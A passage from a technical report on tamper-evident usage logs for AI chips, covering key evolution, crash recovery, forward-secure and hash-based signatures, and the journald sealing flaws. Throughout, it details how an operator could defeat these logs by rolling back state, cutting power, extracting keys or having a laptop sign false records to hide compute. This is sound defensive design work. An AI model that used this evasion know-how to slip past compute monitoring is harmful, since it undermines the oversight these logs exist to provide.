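Blass and Noubir's solution, SLiC, hides the order of the records. It encrypts each new record, writes it to a pseudorandom position in the file, and moves the record that was there to the end. The file initially contains thousands of dummy records, so even the earliest real ones are hidden among others. An attacker who breaks in can't tell which records are the newest, and deleting some at random will probably remove old ones, whose loss a crash couldn't explain. The verifier has the starting secret, so it can repeat the pseudorandom choices and restore the order.

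SLiC assumes that the attacker sees the file only once. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* considers an insider who can see it after every record, as an AI chip's operator can. The insider copies the whole file at record 950, puts the copy back after record 1,000, deletes the keys and crashes the machine. SLiC accepts the old copy because its shuffled order is correct for record 950.

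The paper also shows that if no key information on the machine is trustworthy after a crash, a verifier with only the starting secret can't distinguish this attack from an accident. This is the same problem as truncation by rollback, except that the attacker can blame the missing keys on a crash. Adding a small protected memory doesn't fix the older schemes, because the attacker can still erase it during the break-in.

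### Keys that change at two speeds

The paper's own scheme does need a protected memory, one whose keys the attacker can't read until the break-in. It holds two keys. The fast key changes with every record, as in ordinary key evolution. The slow key changes at random, with a chance of 1 in *m* at each record. For each record, the logging device does the following:

1. It replaces the fast key with the next one.
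2. It hashes the slow key together with the record's number. If the result is below a set limit, the slow key changes.
3. If the slow key didn't change, the device computes the record's MAC with the fast key. If it did change, the device uses the new slow key and includes the old one in the calculation.
4. It deletes the old keys.

The old slow key in step 3 prevents the attacker from searching the file for the last record that used the slow key.

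After a crash, the verifier uses the log's length and the expendable range to work out which slow keys the memory could hold. If the memory holds any other slow key, or none, the verifier can't trust the log. A missing slow key is suspicious because a crash can destroy it only while it is being changed, and changes are rare. If α is the chance that a crash destroys a key during an update, an honest crash loses both keys with probability α²/*m*.

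The attacker's best option is to leave the slow key alone and hope that it didn't change during the records removed. For a cut of *cs* + ℓ records, the paper limits the chance of success to:

(1 − 1/*m*)^ℓ × 1 / (⌊*cs*/*m*⌋ + 1)

The brackets around *cs*/*m* mean rounding down. For example, an hourly usage log might have a cache size of 1 and a slow key that changes once a day on average, so *m* is 24. An operator who removes 50 records has ℓ = 49 and escapes detection with a probability of up to 12 per cent. An operator who did the same on ten chips would escape detection on all of them about once in a billion attempts.

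A larger *m* makes honest key losses rarer but lets an attacker cut more records. The paper suggests using several slow keys that change at different rates, so that a crash almost never destroys them all. It also considers changing the slow key at a random point in each block of *m* records, which would limit an attacker to cutting *m* records beyond those a crash can explain.

In the paper's tests, the two-speed scheme was more than twice as fast as SLiC, measured by the average time to log about a million events.

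| Scheme | Desktop computer | Raspberry Pi 3 | Attacker it resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2 seconds | 19 seconds | None |
| SLiC | 96 seconds | 789 seconds | One who sees the file once |
| Two-speed keys | 40 seconds | 324 seconds | One who sees the file after every record |

Even the Raspberry Pi handled 3,200 events a second with two-speed keys, which is enough for the kernel event rates that Tencent measured. The two-speed scheme also leaves the records readable and in order, while with SLiC the verifier has to undo the shuffling before finding any record.

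A working counter or a recent anchor would detect the 50-record cut with certainty, so two-speed keys make the most sense for a chip that has neither. They would also fail against an operator who could copy and restore the protected memory, and the verifier could forge records because it shares the starting keys with the chip.

### Recovering lost records

The schemes described so far can only detect missing records. *Forward Integrity and Crash Recovery for Secure Logs* (Blass and Noubir, 2019) introduces a code that can recover them. The code uses XOR, which compares two bit strings and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. XORing a string twice with the same second string restores the original.

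In a simplified version, the three records are 0101, 0011 and 1001, and the log has four cells. The device XORs each record into two neighbouring cells.

| Cell | Records in it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0101 |
| 2 | First and second | 0110 |
| 3 | Second and third | 1010 |
| 4 | Third | 1001 |

The verifier can recover all three records after the loss of any one cell. For example, if a crash destroys cell 1, the verifier reads the third record from cell 4, XORs it with cell 3 to get the second record, 0011, and XORs that with cell 2 to get the first, 0101.

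The real scheme uses a key to encrypt each record and XOR it into about five pseudorandomly chosen cells, then replaces the key. Blass and Noubir's patent *Secure and encrypted logging systems and methods with data recovery* (2021) adds an integrity tag to each cell. If an attacker alters a cell, its tag no longer matches, so the verifier can treat the cell as lost and recover its contents from the other cells.

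The code tolerates the loss or alteration of about √*n* of *n* records, or about 209 in a five-year log of 43,800 hourly records. Blass and Noubir put the extra storage at 12 per cent, but the percentage would be higher for short records. At a 128-bit security level, the patent's encryption data, tag and key number add 64 bytes to each cell, almost a third of the size of a 200-byte usage record.

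The code protects well against a failing disk or an intruder who damages part of a log. It does not stop an operator from deleting the whole table, or from restoring an old copy of the table and its keys. In a usage log, it would mainly benefit honest operators, who could recover itemised entries whose loss they would otherwise have to explain.

### When to report a record as safe

A party that relies on a record has to know whether it would survive a crash. The logging unit should send a durable acknowledgement, which confirms that the record would survive, only after the write has finished. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) applies this rule to a log of AI policy decisions, such as whether to allow a user's request. Each decision comes with a signed receipt that states whether the record is durable. In the fast mode, the system returns the receipt while the record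 may still be in volatile memory, and the receipt marks the record as not durable. In the two slower modes, the system waits for the operating system to confirm the write to storage before it returns the receipt.

On an Apple M4 Pro with four workers, the fast mode handled 27,193 requests a second, with a typical delay of 0.14 milliseconds. Waiting for storage cut this to about 242 requests a second and raised the delay to 16 milliseconds. More workers didn't help, because the records had to be saved one at a time to keep their order.

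A 16-millisecond delay is no problem for an hourly usage record or for an itemised log with ten entries a second. At 1,700 entries a second, a unit with similar storage would have to save at least eight entries at a time and acknowledge them together.

If a write fails, Beshane's system stops instead of skipping a record number. After a restart, it discards an incomplete final record, but does not continue if any complete record is corrupt or any record number is missing. Checking and sorting 100,000 records took just under a second.

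A logging unit has to save its state before it releases a signature. Suppose it signs record 951, sends it out, and loses power before saving. It restarts at record 950 and signs a different record 951. The verifier now has two conflicting signed records, which look like proof of a fork even though the operator did nothing wrong. If the unit saves the full record first, it can sign the same one again after the restart. Beshane's system handles repeated requests this way, returning the original decision and receipt without adding a second record.

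Durable in this sense means only that the record survives a crash. Beshane does not cover rollback or an attacker with full control of the machine, and an operator could install a drive that confirms writes it never makes. A usage log should therefore have separate labels for records on the operator's disk, records covered by the chip's protected state, and records whose checkpoint an outside party holds. A verifier should rely only on the last two.

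### Which crashes call for an inspection

TPMs already count suspicious power cuts. According to Zimmerman's *tpm*, a change to the Linux kernel, a TPM 2.0 that loses power without a shutdown command may lose unsaved data. It also raises the counter it uses to detect password guessing, and after enough such events it locks the user out. A usage log could likewise allow a limited number of unexplained cuts, then require an inspection instead of locking an expensive chip.

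The Llama 3 figures can help set the limit. If every interruption had cut the power to one eight-GPU server, each server would have lost power about once in 232 days. In a fleet of 100,000 chips with the same failure rate, about four servers a month would have three or more unplanned cuts by chance. A limit of four cuts a month would produce a false alarm about once in eight months. Real faults cluster because a bad power supply fails repeatedly, so the parties to an agreement would need to adjust the limit after some experience.

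Other patterns call for an inspection even when cuts are rare:

- Records are missing from before the expendable range. No honest crash explains this, so one case is enough.
- The cuts come just before scheduled saves. The chance that five random cuts all fall in the last five minutes of an hour is 1 in 248,832.
- The cuts repeatedly follow firmware changes or other single events, and the records of those events are missing.
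- The last write is missing after several cuts, although the capacitor passes its tests.

A site-wide power failure should appear in every chip's log at about the same time, and the electricity company can confirm it. If one server keeps losing power, the inspector can have its power supply replaced and check the capacitor and the wiring to the flash chip. If the cuts continue after the repair, they are much harder to blame on the hardware.

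## Changing the signing key and erasing the old one

If a logging unit signs every record with one permanent key, an operator who extracts that key can rewrite any record in the log. The unit can limit the damage by changing the key at regular intervals and destroying the old one. An operator who extracts the current key then can't forge records from earlier periods. This property is called forward security, and the two-speed keys in the previous section also depend on it.

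### A key stolen on day 50

In each period, the unit computes the next key from the current one and then erases the current one:

*k*ᵢ₊₁ = PRF(*k*ᵢ)

PRF stands for pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key, and nobody can feasibly work back from *k*ᵢ₊₁ to *k*ᵢ. Bellare and Yee's *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001) builds forward-secure MACs from a generator of this kind and applies them to access logs. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* uses a hash function instead and changes the key after every entry.

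Suppose a chip writes a record every hour and changes its key at midnight. At 18:00 on day 50, the operator extracts the key.

| Records | Key that protects them | Can the operator forge them? |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 49 | Erased | No |
| Day 50, including the 18 records already written | The stolen key | Yes |
| Day 51 onwards | Keys computed from the stolen one | Yes |

Those 18 records cover 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations at the working rate. Changing the key after every record would expose at most one record. Schneier and Kelsey point out that a thief who attacks after the unit writes a record but before it changes the key can still alter that record.

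The verifier also has to check every MAC. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, each MAC covers the latest hash in a chain, and Ma and Tsudik found an attack that works if the verifier checks only the last MAC. An operator who stole the day-50 key could change a record from day 30, recalculate all the later hashes, and put a valid MAC on the last record of day 60. The MACs from days 30 to 49 would no longer match, but the verifier wouldn't check them.

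Anchors already protect the history they cover, even from someone who holds the key. With hourly anchors, forward security protects at most an extra hour of records, but it matters much more for a chip that reports once a month. Schneier and Kelsey describe this as a trade-off between how often a machine reports and how often its owner expects a break-in. They also suggest that machines copy each other's latest hashes into their own logs. If chip A's log contained chip B's hash from day 30, an operator with B's key couldn't rewrite B's earlier records without contradicting A's log.

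### Who else could forge the log

A verifier who checks a log's MACs needs a copy of the first key, which is enough to forge the entire log. Ma and Tsudik reduce this risk by having the machine keep two tags, each with its own series of keys. An auditor gets the first key of one series, while a trusted server keeps the first keys of both, so an auditor who alters the log can't forge the other tag, which the server can check. If two rival states each held the first key of a different series, each could trust its own tag but couldn't use it to prove to a third party that the log was unaltered.

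Schneier and Kelsey derive an encryption key for each entry from that entry's MAC key. Someone with only the encryption key can read the entry but can't check or forge it, so a regulator could let an outside expert read selected kernel entries.

With signatures, the verifier needs no secret. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) used public keys to let someone check a log without being able to write one. Forward security then requires a private key that changes while the public key stays the same. Bellare and Miner introduced forward-secure signatures in 1999, according to *Simple Forward-Secure Signatures From Any Signature Scheme* (Krawczyk, 2001).

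Bellare and Miner's scheme uses repeated squaring. In a simplified version with the number 3233 from the earlier RSA example, the private number for day 1 is 100. Each midnight, the unit squares the number, divides by 3233 and keeps the remainder. This gives 301 for day 2 and 77 for day 3, and one more squaring gives the public number, 2696. To sign on day 2, the unit proves that it knows a number that becomes 2696 after two squarings, without revealing it. Someone who steals 77 on day 3 would have to reverse the squaring to recover 301, and with large numbers that is as hard as factoring. The unit must also destroy the factors, 61 and 53, when it creates the keys, because anyone who has them can compute the earlier private numbers.

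The number of squarings fixes the number of periods in advance. Ma and Tsudik get around this limit by using the last key to sign the public key for the next series. A 2002 construction by Malkin, Micciancio and Miner has no practical limit on the number of periods. It combines many key pairs from any ordinary signature scheme, and the resources it needs grow slowly with the number of periods used so far.

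For a usage log, a simpler method might be enough. On its first day, the logging unit could use one evolving secret to generate a key pair for each day of the next five years (1,826 days), and give the verifier the list of public keys. At 32 bytes per key, the list would take 58 KB per chip, or 5.8 GB for 100,000 chips. Signatures would be ordinary, and the unit would need to keep only the current secret.

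### One tag for the whole log

Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *Efficient, Compromise Resilient and Append-only Cryptographic Schemes for Secure Audit Logging*, note that forward-secure signatures alone don't prevent truncation, because the signatures on the remaining records are still valid. Ma and Tsudik's solution is an aggregate tag, which combines the MACs of all the records so far:

*t*ᵢ = H(*t*ᵢ₋₁, MAC(*k*ᵢ, recordᵢ))

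After each record, the unit overwrites the old tag and erases both the key and the record's individual MAC. An intruder who arrives at record 1,000 and wants to cut the log to 950 records needs the tag *t*₉₅₀. The unit holds only *t*₁₀₀₀, and recomputing *t*₉₅₀ from the beginning would require the first 950 keys, which have been erased.

This fails if someone saved *t*₉₅₀ when it was current, as an operator can. It also fails if the machine keeps the individual MACs so that a verifier can identify a changed record, because anyone can combine the first 950 MACs into *t*₉₅₀. A later version by Ma and Tsudik prevents this, but Yavuz and colleagues report that it doubles the work of signing and checking. The Linux logging program syslog-ng uses a similar method. According to Arch Linux's *SECURE-LOGGING(7)*, it keeps one MAC for the whole archive in a separate file.

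Aggregate tags also work with signatures, but signatures take much more computation. Ma and Tsudik tested three versions on a 1.73 GHz laptop. One used the BLS scheme, one used Bellare and Miner's scheme, and one used its successor from Abdalla and Reyzin's *A New Forward-Secure Digital Signature Scheme* (2000).

| Underlying scheme | Signing a record and changing the key | Checking 10,000 records | Numbers in the private key |
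|---|---|---|---|
| BLS | 30 ms | 331 seconds | 1 |
| Bellare-Miner | 5.6 ms | 21 seconds | 162 |
| Abdalla-Reyzin | 11.7 ms | 81 seconds | 2 |

Any of these is fast enough for a chip that signs once an hour. Storage is a bigger obstacle for the Bellare-Miner version. Its private key takes up about 21 KB at the tested 1,024-bit size, which is too small for long-term use today, and the unit has to replace the whole key at every change. A verifier using that laptop would need about three weeks to check a year of hourly records from 100,000 chips, even with the fastest version.

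MACs are far quicker to check. In *Faster Yet Safer*, Hoang, Wu and Yuan report 73 nanoseconds for a 256-byte message. At that speed, the same job would take about a minute. Their newer machine explains only a small part of the difference.

Yavuz and colleagues' own scheme, LogFAS, can check any number of records with a small, fixed number of slow operations, plus one fast hash per record. It also uses the same public key for all machines, which would suit a large fleet. However, a central party generates every machine's private keys, so it could forge any log. Each machine must also store key material for all its future records.

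### Flaws in journald's log sealing

A sound key schedule is not enough if the program that checks the log has flaws. Journald, the systemd logging service included in nearly all modern Linux distributions, has offered forward-secure sealing since 2012. By default it changes the key every 15 minutes, and each key belongs to a fixed period of clock time. In *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, Dörre and Ottenhues found three flaws that had been present from the start. All three could be exploited without breaking the MAC or the key generator.

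- The checker rejected records that were too new for their key, but not records that were too old. A thief with the day-50 key could rewrite day 30, seal it with that key, and pass the check.
- If nothing happened in a period, journald changed the key but wrote no seal. An intruder could delete the newest sealed periods, and the gap would look like a quiet spell.
- The seals covered the records but not all of the indexes used to find them. By altering an index, an intruder could hide records from a filtered view, such as a list of entries from one program.

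The systemd developers merged fixes for the first two flaws in version 255, released in December 2023. The second fix is weaker than the one Dörre and Ottenhues proposed. If journald stopped during the last completed period before a break-in, an intruder can still remove entries written after the stop. The third flaw has a published patch, but the developers did not merge it with the other two. *CVE-2023-31437 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), marks it as disputed and says the vendor reportedly denied that any of the findings was a security vulnerability. Dörre and Ottenhues proved that an attacker would have to forge a MAC to break their full corrected design.

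A usage log could have the same flaws. The verifier's software should check that each record belongs to its key's period, require a closing record even for idle periods, and add up the signed records itself instead of relying on an index or summary from the operator.

A chip can't change its key while its power is off. If it loses power at 18:00 on day 50 and restarts on day 70, the day-50 key stays in storage and the records from day 50 can be forged for those 20 days. Dörre and Ottenhues suggest using the old key to seal a count of the skipped periods, which accounts for the gap but doesn't shorten the exposure. Changing the key after every record would shorten it.

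### Changing keys thousands of times a second

An itemised log that changes its key after every record must do so thousands of times a second. KennyLoggings, the kernel-based system described earlier, prepares 200,000 keys in advance. These take up 3.2 MB, and Hoang and colleagues warn that so much secret data is harder to protect from side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or power use. Their system, QuickLog2, computes each key when it needs it and holds only 48 bytes of secret data. It signs a 256-byte message in 205 nanoseconds, compared with 362 for KennyLoggings.

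QuickLog2 saves time by combining tags with XOR instead of a hash. XOR gives the same result in any order, so if two records used the same key, an intruder could swap them unnoticed. QuickLog2 therefore uses a new key for every record, so that a swapped record gets a different tag.

A fast MAC can't protect records that the logging system drops. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, ran seven stress tests, including a simulated mail server, on a machine with 36 logical processor cores. QuickLog2 lost most of its log data in six of them because it relies on Linux's standard audit system, which discards entries under heavy load. Their own system, Nitro, gives each core a separate key and tag so that cores don't wait for each other. It also shortens entries and moves them out of the kernel less often. They compared Nitro with eAudit, a fast logger without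 cryptographic protection.

| System | Log data lost in the stress tests |
|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | 31 to 98 per cent |
| eAudit with Nitro's cryptography added | 10 to 52 per cent |
| eAudit | 0 to 4.9 per cent |
| Nitro | 0 to 2.2 per cent |

Nitro also performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems in the stress tests, and 2 to 10 times better with everyday programs. eAudit performed poorly with added cryptography, which suggests that chip makers should design the counting, signing and storage of an itemised log together. Even a 2 per cent loss is a reason to keep a running total alongside the itemised log.

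Nitro occasionally saves its current tag with the log, so a verifier can tell which part is intact after tampering. An intruder could use a readable tag to cut the log back to the point where the tag was saved, so Nitro encrypts each saved tag with a value that it then erases. However, if the unit hands over a readable tag for an inspection, the operator can keep it.

### Secrets that a chip can't erase

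Forward security depends on erasing the old key permanently. Schneier and Kelsey assume that the machine can delete keys beyond recovery, and Zhao and colleagues assume that nobody can recover an overwritten value. Dörre and Ottenhues caution that secure erasure is "not easy to guarantee". On an AI chip without flash, the current key must also survive power-off, and the two easiest ways to do this both defeat forward security.

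The first is to calculate the day's key at each startup from the day number and a permanent secret in the chip's fuses. Anyone who extracts the secret can calculate the key for any day, including day 1. The key that signs an NVIDIA GPU's attestation report, which also comes from a built-in secret, has the same weakness.

The second is to let the key evolve and save it in a flash chip on the board, encrypted with a permanent wrapping key from the fuses:

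1. On day 1, the logging unit encrypts the first key and saves it. The operator copies the encrypted block.
2. Each midnight, the unit replaces the block with the next day's key.
3. On day 50, the operator extracts the wrapping key, decrypts the day-1 copy, and computes the keys for all 50 days.

A monotonic counter stops the logging unit from accepting an old block, but the operator can still decrypt that block on another computer. Even perfect rollback protection therefore doesn't give a chip forward security.

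Libert, Quisquater and Yung describe forward-secure signatures whose private key is also protected by a second factor, such as a password, and can be updated while encrypted. This helps a person who keeps the password elsewhere. But if the second factor were a permanent secret in the chip, an operator who extracted it could still decrypt old copies of the key.

### Where to keep a key that must disappear

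In the table's scenario, the operator has copied everything that ever left the chip and, on day 50, extracts every secret still inside the protected hardware.

| Where the key is | Records the operator can forge | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Derived from fuses at each start | All | No forward security |
| Outside, under a permanent wrapping key | All | No forward security |
| Outside, under a wrapping key that changes every 30 days | Day 31 onwards | Uses up at least 128 fuses each time |
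| Battery-backed memory | Day 50 onwards | A flat battery destroys the key |
| Rewritable protected memory | Day 50 onwards | Needs a second piece of silicon |

To allow the wrapping key to change, the chip would start with several random 128-bit secrets in its fuses and use the first. After 30 days it would encrypt the current key with the second secret and erase the first by blowing its remaining fuses, which sets every bit to one. The STM32N6's 12,288 fuses could hold 96 such secrets, enough for almost eight years if the chip needed no fuses for anything else. With daily changes they would last about three months.

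Blowing one fuse per period and including the count in the key calculation would use far fewer fuses, but it wouldn't erase the old keys, because a thief with the permanent secret could recalculate them using lower counts.

Battery-backed memory allows much more frequent key changes, but the unit has to start again with a new key after a flat battery or a tamper alarm. If the chip's permanent identity key were enough to approve the new key, an operator who had extracted the identity key could register a key of its own. The verifier should therefore inspect the chip before accepting the new key.

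Rewritable protected memory could be a small die with its own flash, made with an older process and placed in the same package as the AI chip. A secure element on the board could also work. Changing the key daily would take only 1,826 writes in five years, so wear would not be a problem. The connection between the memory and the AI chip is more of a risk, because an operator could record the encrypted traffic and decrypt it after extracting a permanent key. For connections that carry secrets, Schneier and Kelsey require a key exchange with perfect forward secrecy, so that a permanent key stolen later can't be used to decrypt earlier recordings. An RPMB in an eMMC chip doesn't meet this requirement, because it authenticates data without encrypting it.

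### Copies that survive erasure

Keeping two copies of the log state protects it from power cuts, but it can also preserve the old key. The unit therefore has to change keys in a particular order:

1. Sign the day's last record and save it.
2. Write the next key to a spare location and read it back.
3. Overwrite the old key and check that it is gone.
4. Start signing with the new key.

If the unit erased the old key before finishing step 1, a power cut could leave a record that nobody could sign. If the power fails between steps 2 and 3, both keys remain, so after restarting, the unit must erase the old key before doing anything else. An operator who cut the power at that moment and then extracted both keys could forge one extra day.

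Memory can also retain traces of old data, an effect called remanence. Ordinary computer memory can keep its contents for seconds after the power goes off, and much longer when cooled. On-chip memory usually fades faster, though cooling slows this too. A cell that has held the same value for months may also come to favour that value at power-up, which is a greater risk for permanent secrets than for keys that change daily. In flash, many storage controllers spread wear by writing new data to a different location, and leave the old data in place until they need the space, so the logging unit needs direct control over where its keys are stored.

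Copies of the key can also end up in places the designers overlooked, such as a crash report or the registers of an encryption circuit. A compiler may remove the command to overwrite a key because the program never reads that memory again.

The most damaging stray copy is the first key. Ghaf's *Forward Secure Sealing* describes a platform that uses journald's sealing and stores the verification key in a file on the same machine for hourly checks. It tells administrators to back up the key offline immediately. An intruder who reads that file can recompute all the past sealing keys, because journald uses MACs. Ghaf also warns that an intruder with full control can change the result of the machine's own check from fail to pass. It recommends checking exported logs on another machine, but that is reliable only if the intruder never had the verification key.

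Engineers call the deliberate erasure of secrets zeroisation. To test it, they can load a known key into a sample chip with debugging access, make the chip change keys, and search all its memory for the old key and anything calculated from it. They should repeat the test with the power cut at each step and with the chip cooled. A verifier can't do this on chips in service, where debugging access has to stay disabled. A chip also can't prove that it has erased a key, because faulty or malicious firmware could sign the same statement. The verifier therefore has to rely on tests of sample chips and on attestation that the chips in service run the same firmware.

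### What a thief can do with the current key

No key schedule protects records written after the theft. On day 50, the operator could copy the key and the log state to a laptop. The laptop would sign hourly records showing an idle chip, answer the verifier's nonces and produce checkpoints on time. Meanwhile, the real chip would work at full speed and the operator would discard its records. The laptop's log would agree with every earlier anchor. Changing keys more often wouldn't help, because the laptop could compute each new key too.

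An inspector could still expose the fraud by connecting directly to the chip. The chip's running total and latest hash would conflict with the checkpoints from the laptop, unless the operator could also change the chip's protected memory. Measuring the chip's electricity use could reveal the hidden work without a visit.

To hide work this way, the operator has to extract the key without destroying the chip, because the chip still has to do the work. Power analysis and voltage glitches are therefore a greater concern than methods that destroy the chip. However, a dishonest cloud company could profit even from a destroyed chip by using the extracted key to sign records for hours the chip never ran and billing a customer for them.

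A thief can use a stolen key until the chip gets a new secret that the thief can't calculate. Ma and Tsudik mention schemes that renew keys with help from a remote server or separate trusted hardware. But an operator who controls the network could use the laptop in place of the chip during a remote renewal. An inspector would therefore have to renew the key in person, over a direct connection to the chip.

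If every chip has its own key, the operator must also steal many keys. Hiding 10²⁵ operations in a year would take about 800 of them at the working rate. If the maker used the same secret for a whole production run, one extraction would be enough.

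## Signing records that must stay credible for decades

In principle, anyone can calculate a chip's private signing key from the matching public key, without access to the chip. A signature scheme is secure only while that calculation takes too long. If somebody finds a fast method in 2040, they can apply it to a chip's public key from 2027 and sign false records dated 2027, even if the chip erased its private key years before.

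A court or treaty body might read a usage log in 2045 to settle who trained a banned model in 2027, so the log's signatures may need to stay secure for much longer than most. A website's signature, for example, only has to be secure while a visitor connects. A verifier that has held a checkpoint since 2027 can be sure that nobody has altered it, but needs the signature to convince anyone else that the chip produced it. Once people can forge that kind of signature, the operator can disown the whole log as a forgery.

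The best-known threat is a large quantum computer, which would break both RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed disallowing both schemes after 2035 (Regenscheid, 2026). An executive order has since brought the deadline for US federal systems forward to 2030, according to Otto (2026). On the timeline given earlier, chips with sealed logs would not be widespread until 2032 at the earliest, so their designers have little reason to depend on either scheme alone.

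### A signature made only of hashes

Hash-based signatures need no mathematics beyond a hash function. *Recommendation for Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes* (Cooper, Apon and colleagues, 2020), published as NIST SP 800-208, approves Leighton-Micali signatures (LMS) and the eXtended Merkle Signature Scheme (XMSS). Both are secure as long as nobody can work back from a hash to an input that produces it, and cryptographers expect good hash functions to resist attacks by quantum computers. A usage log already depends on a hash function for its chain and tree, so signing it with a hash-based scheme avoids the second security assumption that an elliptic-curve signature would add.

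Both schemes start from a one-time signature. A simplified version of the earlier toy hash function, which squares a number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997, can illustrate it. To sign a single digit from 0 to 3, the signer picks two secrets, 58 and 71, and hashes each three times.

| Chain | Secret | Hashed once | Hashed twice | Hashed three times (public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 58 | 373 | 546 | 13 |
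| Checksum | 71 | 56 | 145 | 88 |

To sign the digit 1, the signer releases the first secret value hashed once, which is 373. The checksum is 3 minus the digit, or 2, so the signer also releases the second secret value hashed twice, which is 145. The verifier hashes 373 twice more to get 13 and 145 once more to get 88, which match the public key.

The checksum prevents a simple forgery. Anyone could hash 373 once to get 546, the right value for the digit 2. But the digit 2 has a checksum of 1, so the forger would also need 56, and would have to reverse the hash function to get it from 145.

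A real signature covers the 64 hexadecimal digits of the record's hash and three checksum digits, which takes 67 chains of 15 steps each. The 67 released values total 2,144 bytes.

### A tree of one-time keys

A logging unit needs thousands of one-time keys. It hashes the public part of each key to make a leaf and builds a Merkle tree over the leaves. The 32-byte root becomes the unit's long-term public key. Each signature contains the leaf's number, a random value that the unit hashes with the record, the one-time signature and an inclusion proof. The verifier calculates the leaf from the one-time signature and follows the proof to the root.

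The leaf number can double as the record's sequence number. The unit hashes the leaf number together with the record, so the operator can't relabel a signature, and a missing number reveals a gap in the log. This works only if the unit uses the tree only for records. Replies to a verifier's nonces would also use up leaves and create false gaps, so they need a separate tree.

The tree's height fixes the number of signatures in advance. The unit has to calculate every leaf before it can calculate the root. The last column below assumes 11 million hashes a second, the speed of one server processor core in NIST's figures.

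| Height | Signatures | At one a minute | At one an hour | Time to create the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 hours | 43 days | 0.1 seconds |
| 15 | 32,768 | 23 days | 3.7 years | 3 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2 years | 120 years | 1.6 minutes |
| 25 | 33,554,432 | 64 years | 3,800 years | 51 minutes |

Five years of hourly records need 43,800 signatures, so a tree of height 20 is more than enough. An itemised log with ten entries a second would use up a tree of height 25 in 39 days, so the unit would have to sign entries in batches.

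A tree of height 20 contains about 67 MB of hashes. These aren't secret, so the unit can leave them on the operator's disk and check each proof against the root before using it.

A single tree can have a height of up to 25 in LMS and 20 in XMSS. Both schemes can also stack trees, so that leaves of a top tree sign the roots of lower trees. The unit can then create the lower trees as it needs them, though each signature contains at least two one-time signatures.

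Cooper and colleagues require the private key to stay inside tamper-resistant hardware. PQShield's *Deploying hash-based signatures with IETF guidance* objects that this rules out ordinary backups, and Moody (2024) announced in *Update on SP 800-208* that NIST planned to revise the rule to allow key export. The strict version is better for a usage log, because an operator with a backup of the key could sign records on another machine. Neither version provides forward security, because one secret seed generates all of a tree's one-time keys.

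### What happens when two records use one leaf

In the toy example, the unit has signed the digit 1 and released 373 and 145. The operator then restores an old log state, and the unit reuses the leaf to sign the digit 3. It releases 13 and, because the checksum is 0, the secret 71. The operator takes 373 from the first signature and 71 from the second and hashes each once. The results, 546 and 56, are a valid signature on the digit 2, which the unit never signed.

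With real hashes, the operator has to search for a forgery. In each chain, it can calculate every value from the lower of the two signed digits upwards. It can also choose the random value in the signature, so it can write any false record and try random values until all the digits fall within those ranges. By a rough calculation, about one try in two trillion fits the 64 digits for a typical pair of signatures, and fitting the checksum too can take a hundred times longer. A GPU can compute billions of hashes a second, so one of the operator's thousands of GPUs would need minutes to hours.

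A rollback is much more damaging with a hash-based tree than with an ordinary signature scheme. Suppose the operator restores the log state from record 950 after record 1,000, and the unit writes 50 new records. With an ordinary scheme, the operator can choose between two signed histories but can't forge a third. With a hash-based tree, each of those 50 leaves has been used to sign two records, so the operator can forge records 951 to 1,000 with any totals it likes. If the reused leaf were in the top tree of a stack, the operator could sign the root of its own lower tree and produce thousands of records.

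An accidental power cut can cause the same reuse. Cooper and colleagues therefore require the hardware to save the next leaf number before it releases a signature.

### Reserving leaves in advance

The unit can reserve leaves in batches, much as it can charge for work before the chip does it. Before using leaves 1 to 24, it saves 25 as the place to resume. If the power fails at leaf 10, the unit restarts at 25 and never uses 11 to 24. The unit wastes some leaves this way but can't use any leaf twice, and it needs only one protected write per batch.

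The saved number still needs protection from rollback. Cooper and colleagues suggest choosing the leaf from a monotonic counter. Signing in batches makes it practical to use even fuses as that counter. At one record an hour and one batch a day, the unit would blow 1,826 fuses in five years, plus one for each restart, and the STM32N6 has 12,288 fuses.

This prevents forgery but still allows some truncation. After a restart, the verifier can't tell whether missing leaf numbers belong to records the operator deleted or leaves the unit skipped. With a batch of 24, each restart could hide up to 23 hours of detail, though a protected running total would still include the work. As with any limited counter, the chip should stop when the leaves or fuses run out.

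### Comparing the alternatives

NIST has standardised two post-quantum signature schemes that don't need the signer to remember a leaf number. The security of the main one, ML-DSA, depends on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Caliptra, the open root of trust described earlier, uses ML-DSA-87, the strongest version.

SLH-DSA is a stateless hash-based signature scheme. It chooses keys pseudorandomly from a structure large enough for 2⁶⁴ signatures, and the keys at the bottom remain secure if they are occasionally reused.

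The table adds each signature to the 136 bytes of other fields in an hourly record.

| Scheme | Signature | Records from 100,000 chips in a year | Time to sign | What a rollback allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve (P-256) | 64 bytes | 175 GB | Under a millisecond | A choice of two signed histories |
| LMS, height 20 | 2,828 bytes | 2.6 TB | Under a millisecond | Forged records at every reused leaf |
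| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | 2.2 TB | Under a millisecond | A choice of two signed histories |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 bytes | 4.2 TB | Under a millisecond | A choice of two signed histories |
| SLH-DSA, smallest version | 7,856 bytes | 7 TB | 0.2 seconds | A choice of two signed histories |

The LMS figure is for the 67-chain version. A version with 34 longer chains cuts the signature to 1,772 bytes, but creating the key takes almost nine times as much hashing. There are also versions with 192-bit hashes, but Cooper and colleagues warn that a signer with an extremely large amount of computing power might find two messages with the same hash. The operator of an AI data centre is an unusually well-equipped adversary, so a usage log should use 256-bit hashes.

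SLH-DSA's large signatures matter less if a chip makes fewer of them. The chip could sign hourly records with a short elliptic-curve signature and add one SLH-DSA signature to a checkpoint at midnight. The hash chain would extend that signature's protection to all of the day's records. The SLH-DSA signatures would take up 2.9 MB per chip per year.

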